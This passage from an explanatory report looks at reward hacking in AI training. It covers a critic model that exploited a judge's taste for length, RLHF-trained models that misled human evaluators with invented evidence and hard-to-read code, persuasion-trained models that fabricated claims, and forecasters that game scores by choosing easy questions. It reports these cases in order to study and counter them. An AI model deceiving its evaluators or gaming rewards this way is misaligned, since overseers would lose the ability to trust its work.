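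Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to keep accuracy from declining after its peak. They trained a model to solve maths problems and also to criticize its own solutions for a weaker judge. Solutions were rewarded for persuading the judge, and criticisms for persuading it that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without criticism and 77.3% when training used the true answers. More importantly, it stayed near its peak.

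The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting them to 150 words restored the balance, but left less room to explain a real error. The method may also work less well on open-ended tasks, because it is harder to settle whether a drug report is too optimistic than to point to a wrong step in a calculation.

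In most of these studies the better judge is itself a model, so a reported improvement means that a stronger or separate model rated the work more highly. The exceptions include the maths experiments, where the researchers know the answers.

### People under the same pressure

Training can also exploit the mistakes of human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on automatic scores designed to imitate human approval. They then asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program.

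| Task and training score | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judge trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, judge trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely changed. On the story questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so laziness doesn't explain the higher approval.

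Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the training code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The judge that scored the answers was not given the stories, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

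The three corrected these problems in one of the two story settings and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the hacking didn't return. The cut text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but doesn't by itself explain the hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluations. They thought the programming result was less affected, although about a third of the programming problems had lost some text.

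In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argues that training software often shortens texts and that real evaluators rarely have time to check long sources. These points don't make the experiment representative of careful training, in which a developer would give both the model and the judge the text they need. The measured effect on people still matters for work that nobody can check properly, such as the heart drug report before the trial's result is known.

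### Fresh expert audits

Experts who took no part in training can catch problems that a judge misses by grading new answers from the trained model. They need only a small random sample to notice a common trick. If 5% of a model's reports describe an invented trial, a random sample of 60 will include at least one such report about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Reading some of the judge's highest-scoring reports as well would reveal rarer tricks, because reports that exploit the judge's mistakes are concentrated there. These extra reports can't be included in any estimate of average quality.

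An auditor who finds a flawed report must also recognize its errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many wrong answers. An auditor needs enough time to look up the cited trials, and the developer could test auditors by mixing in reports with known errors.

Audits also become less independent when developers act on them. Developers who keep the version that auditors liked best are more likely to keep one that benefits from the auditors' blind spots. A second group of experts should grade the version the developers choose.

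Using the experts' scores directly in training would take far more of their time. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced a flawed checker with a perfect one on some training steps. When the model had learned to exploit the worst flaw, they had to use the perfect checker on every second step to prevent accuracy from collapsing, and even then the model kept exploiting the flaw. Few developers could afford to have cardiologists score half the steps in a training run.

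### Gaming outcomes and replications

Scoring forecasts by outcomes removes the most direct way to exploit a judge, because a drug trial's result doesn't depend on how well a report about it reads. But the outcome has to measure what the developer wants. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained only on how far they shifted a simulated listener's belief, which is a real outcome of the conversation but doesn't measure honesty. In one test with stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

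A model could also game true outcomes by choosing what to predict, since easy questions bring better Brier scores. Suppose a model may pick ten forecasts for its drug report. It includes one on whether the trial will succeed, which has a 65% chance, and nine on near-certainties, such as whether the company will still exist next month, each with a 99% chance. With honest probabilities, its expected average score is

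(0.2275 + 9 × 0.0099) / 10 ≈ 0.03

The trial forecast alone has an expected score of 0.2275, which looks far worse even though it is the forecast the investor wants. The developer can prevent this by choosing the questions or correcting for their difficulty, as ForecastBench does.

A model that can act in the world might also influence the events it predicts. A widely read forecast that a trial will fail could discourage patients from enrolling and so help cause the failure. This risk is small for a private report to one investor and larger for an agent that can publish or trade.

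Rewarding replication also encourages safe claims. Suppose one system restates 100 known effects, of which 95 replicate, and another proposes 100 new ones, of which 40 replicate. A score based on the replication rate puts the first system far ahead, although only the second has discovered anything. Vague claims also have an advantage, since it is easier to confirm that a drug "works differently in older patients" than that it prevents three more heart attacks per 100 of them.

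Developers can require a model to state, for each claim, the size of the effect and the result that would count against it, and have an independent team choose which claims to test. They can also give more credit for important new findings than for familiar ones. Somebody then has to decide how new and important each claim is, preferably before the replication begins. A model trained on that score could learn to make ordinary claims sound important.
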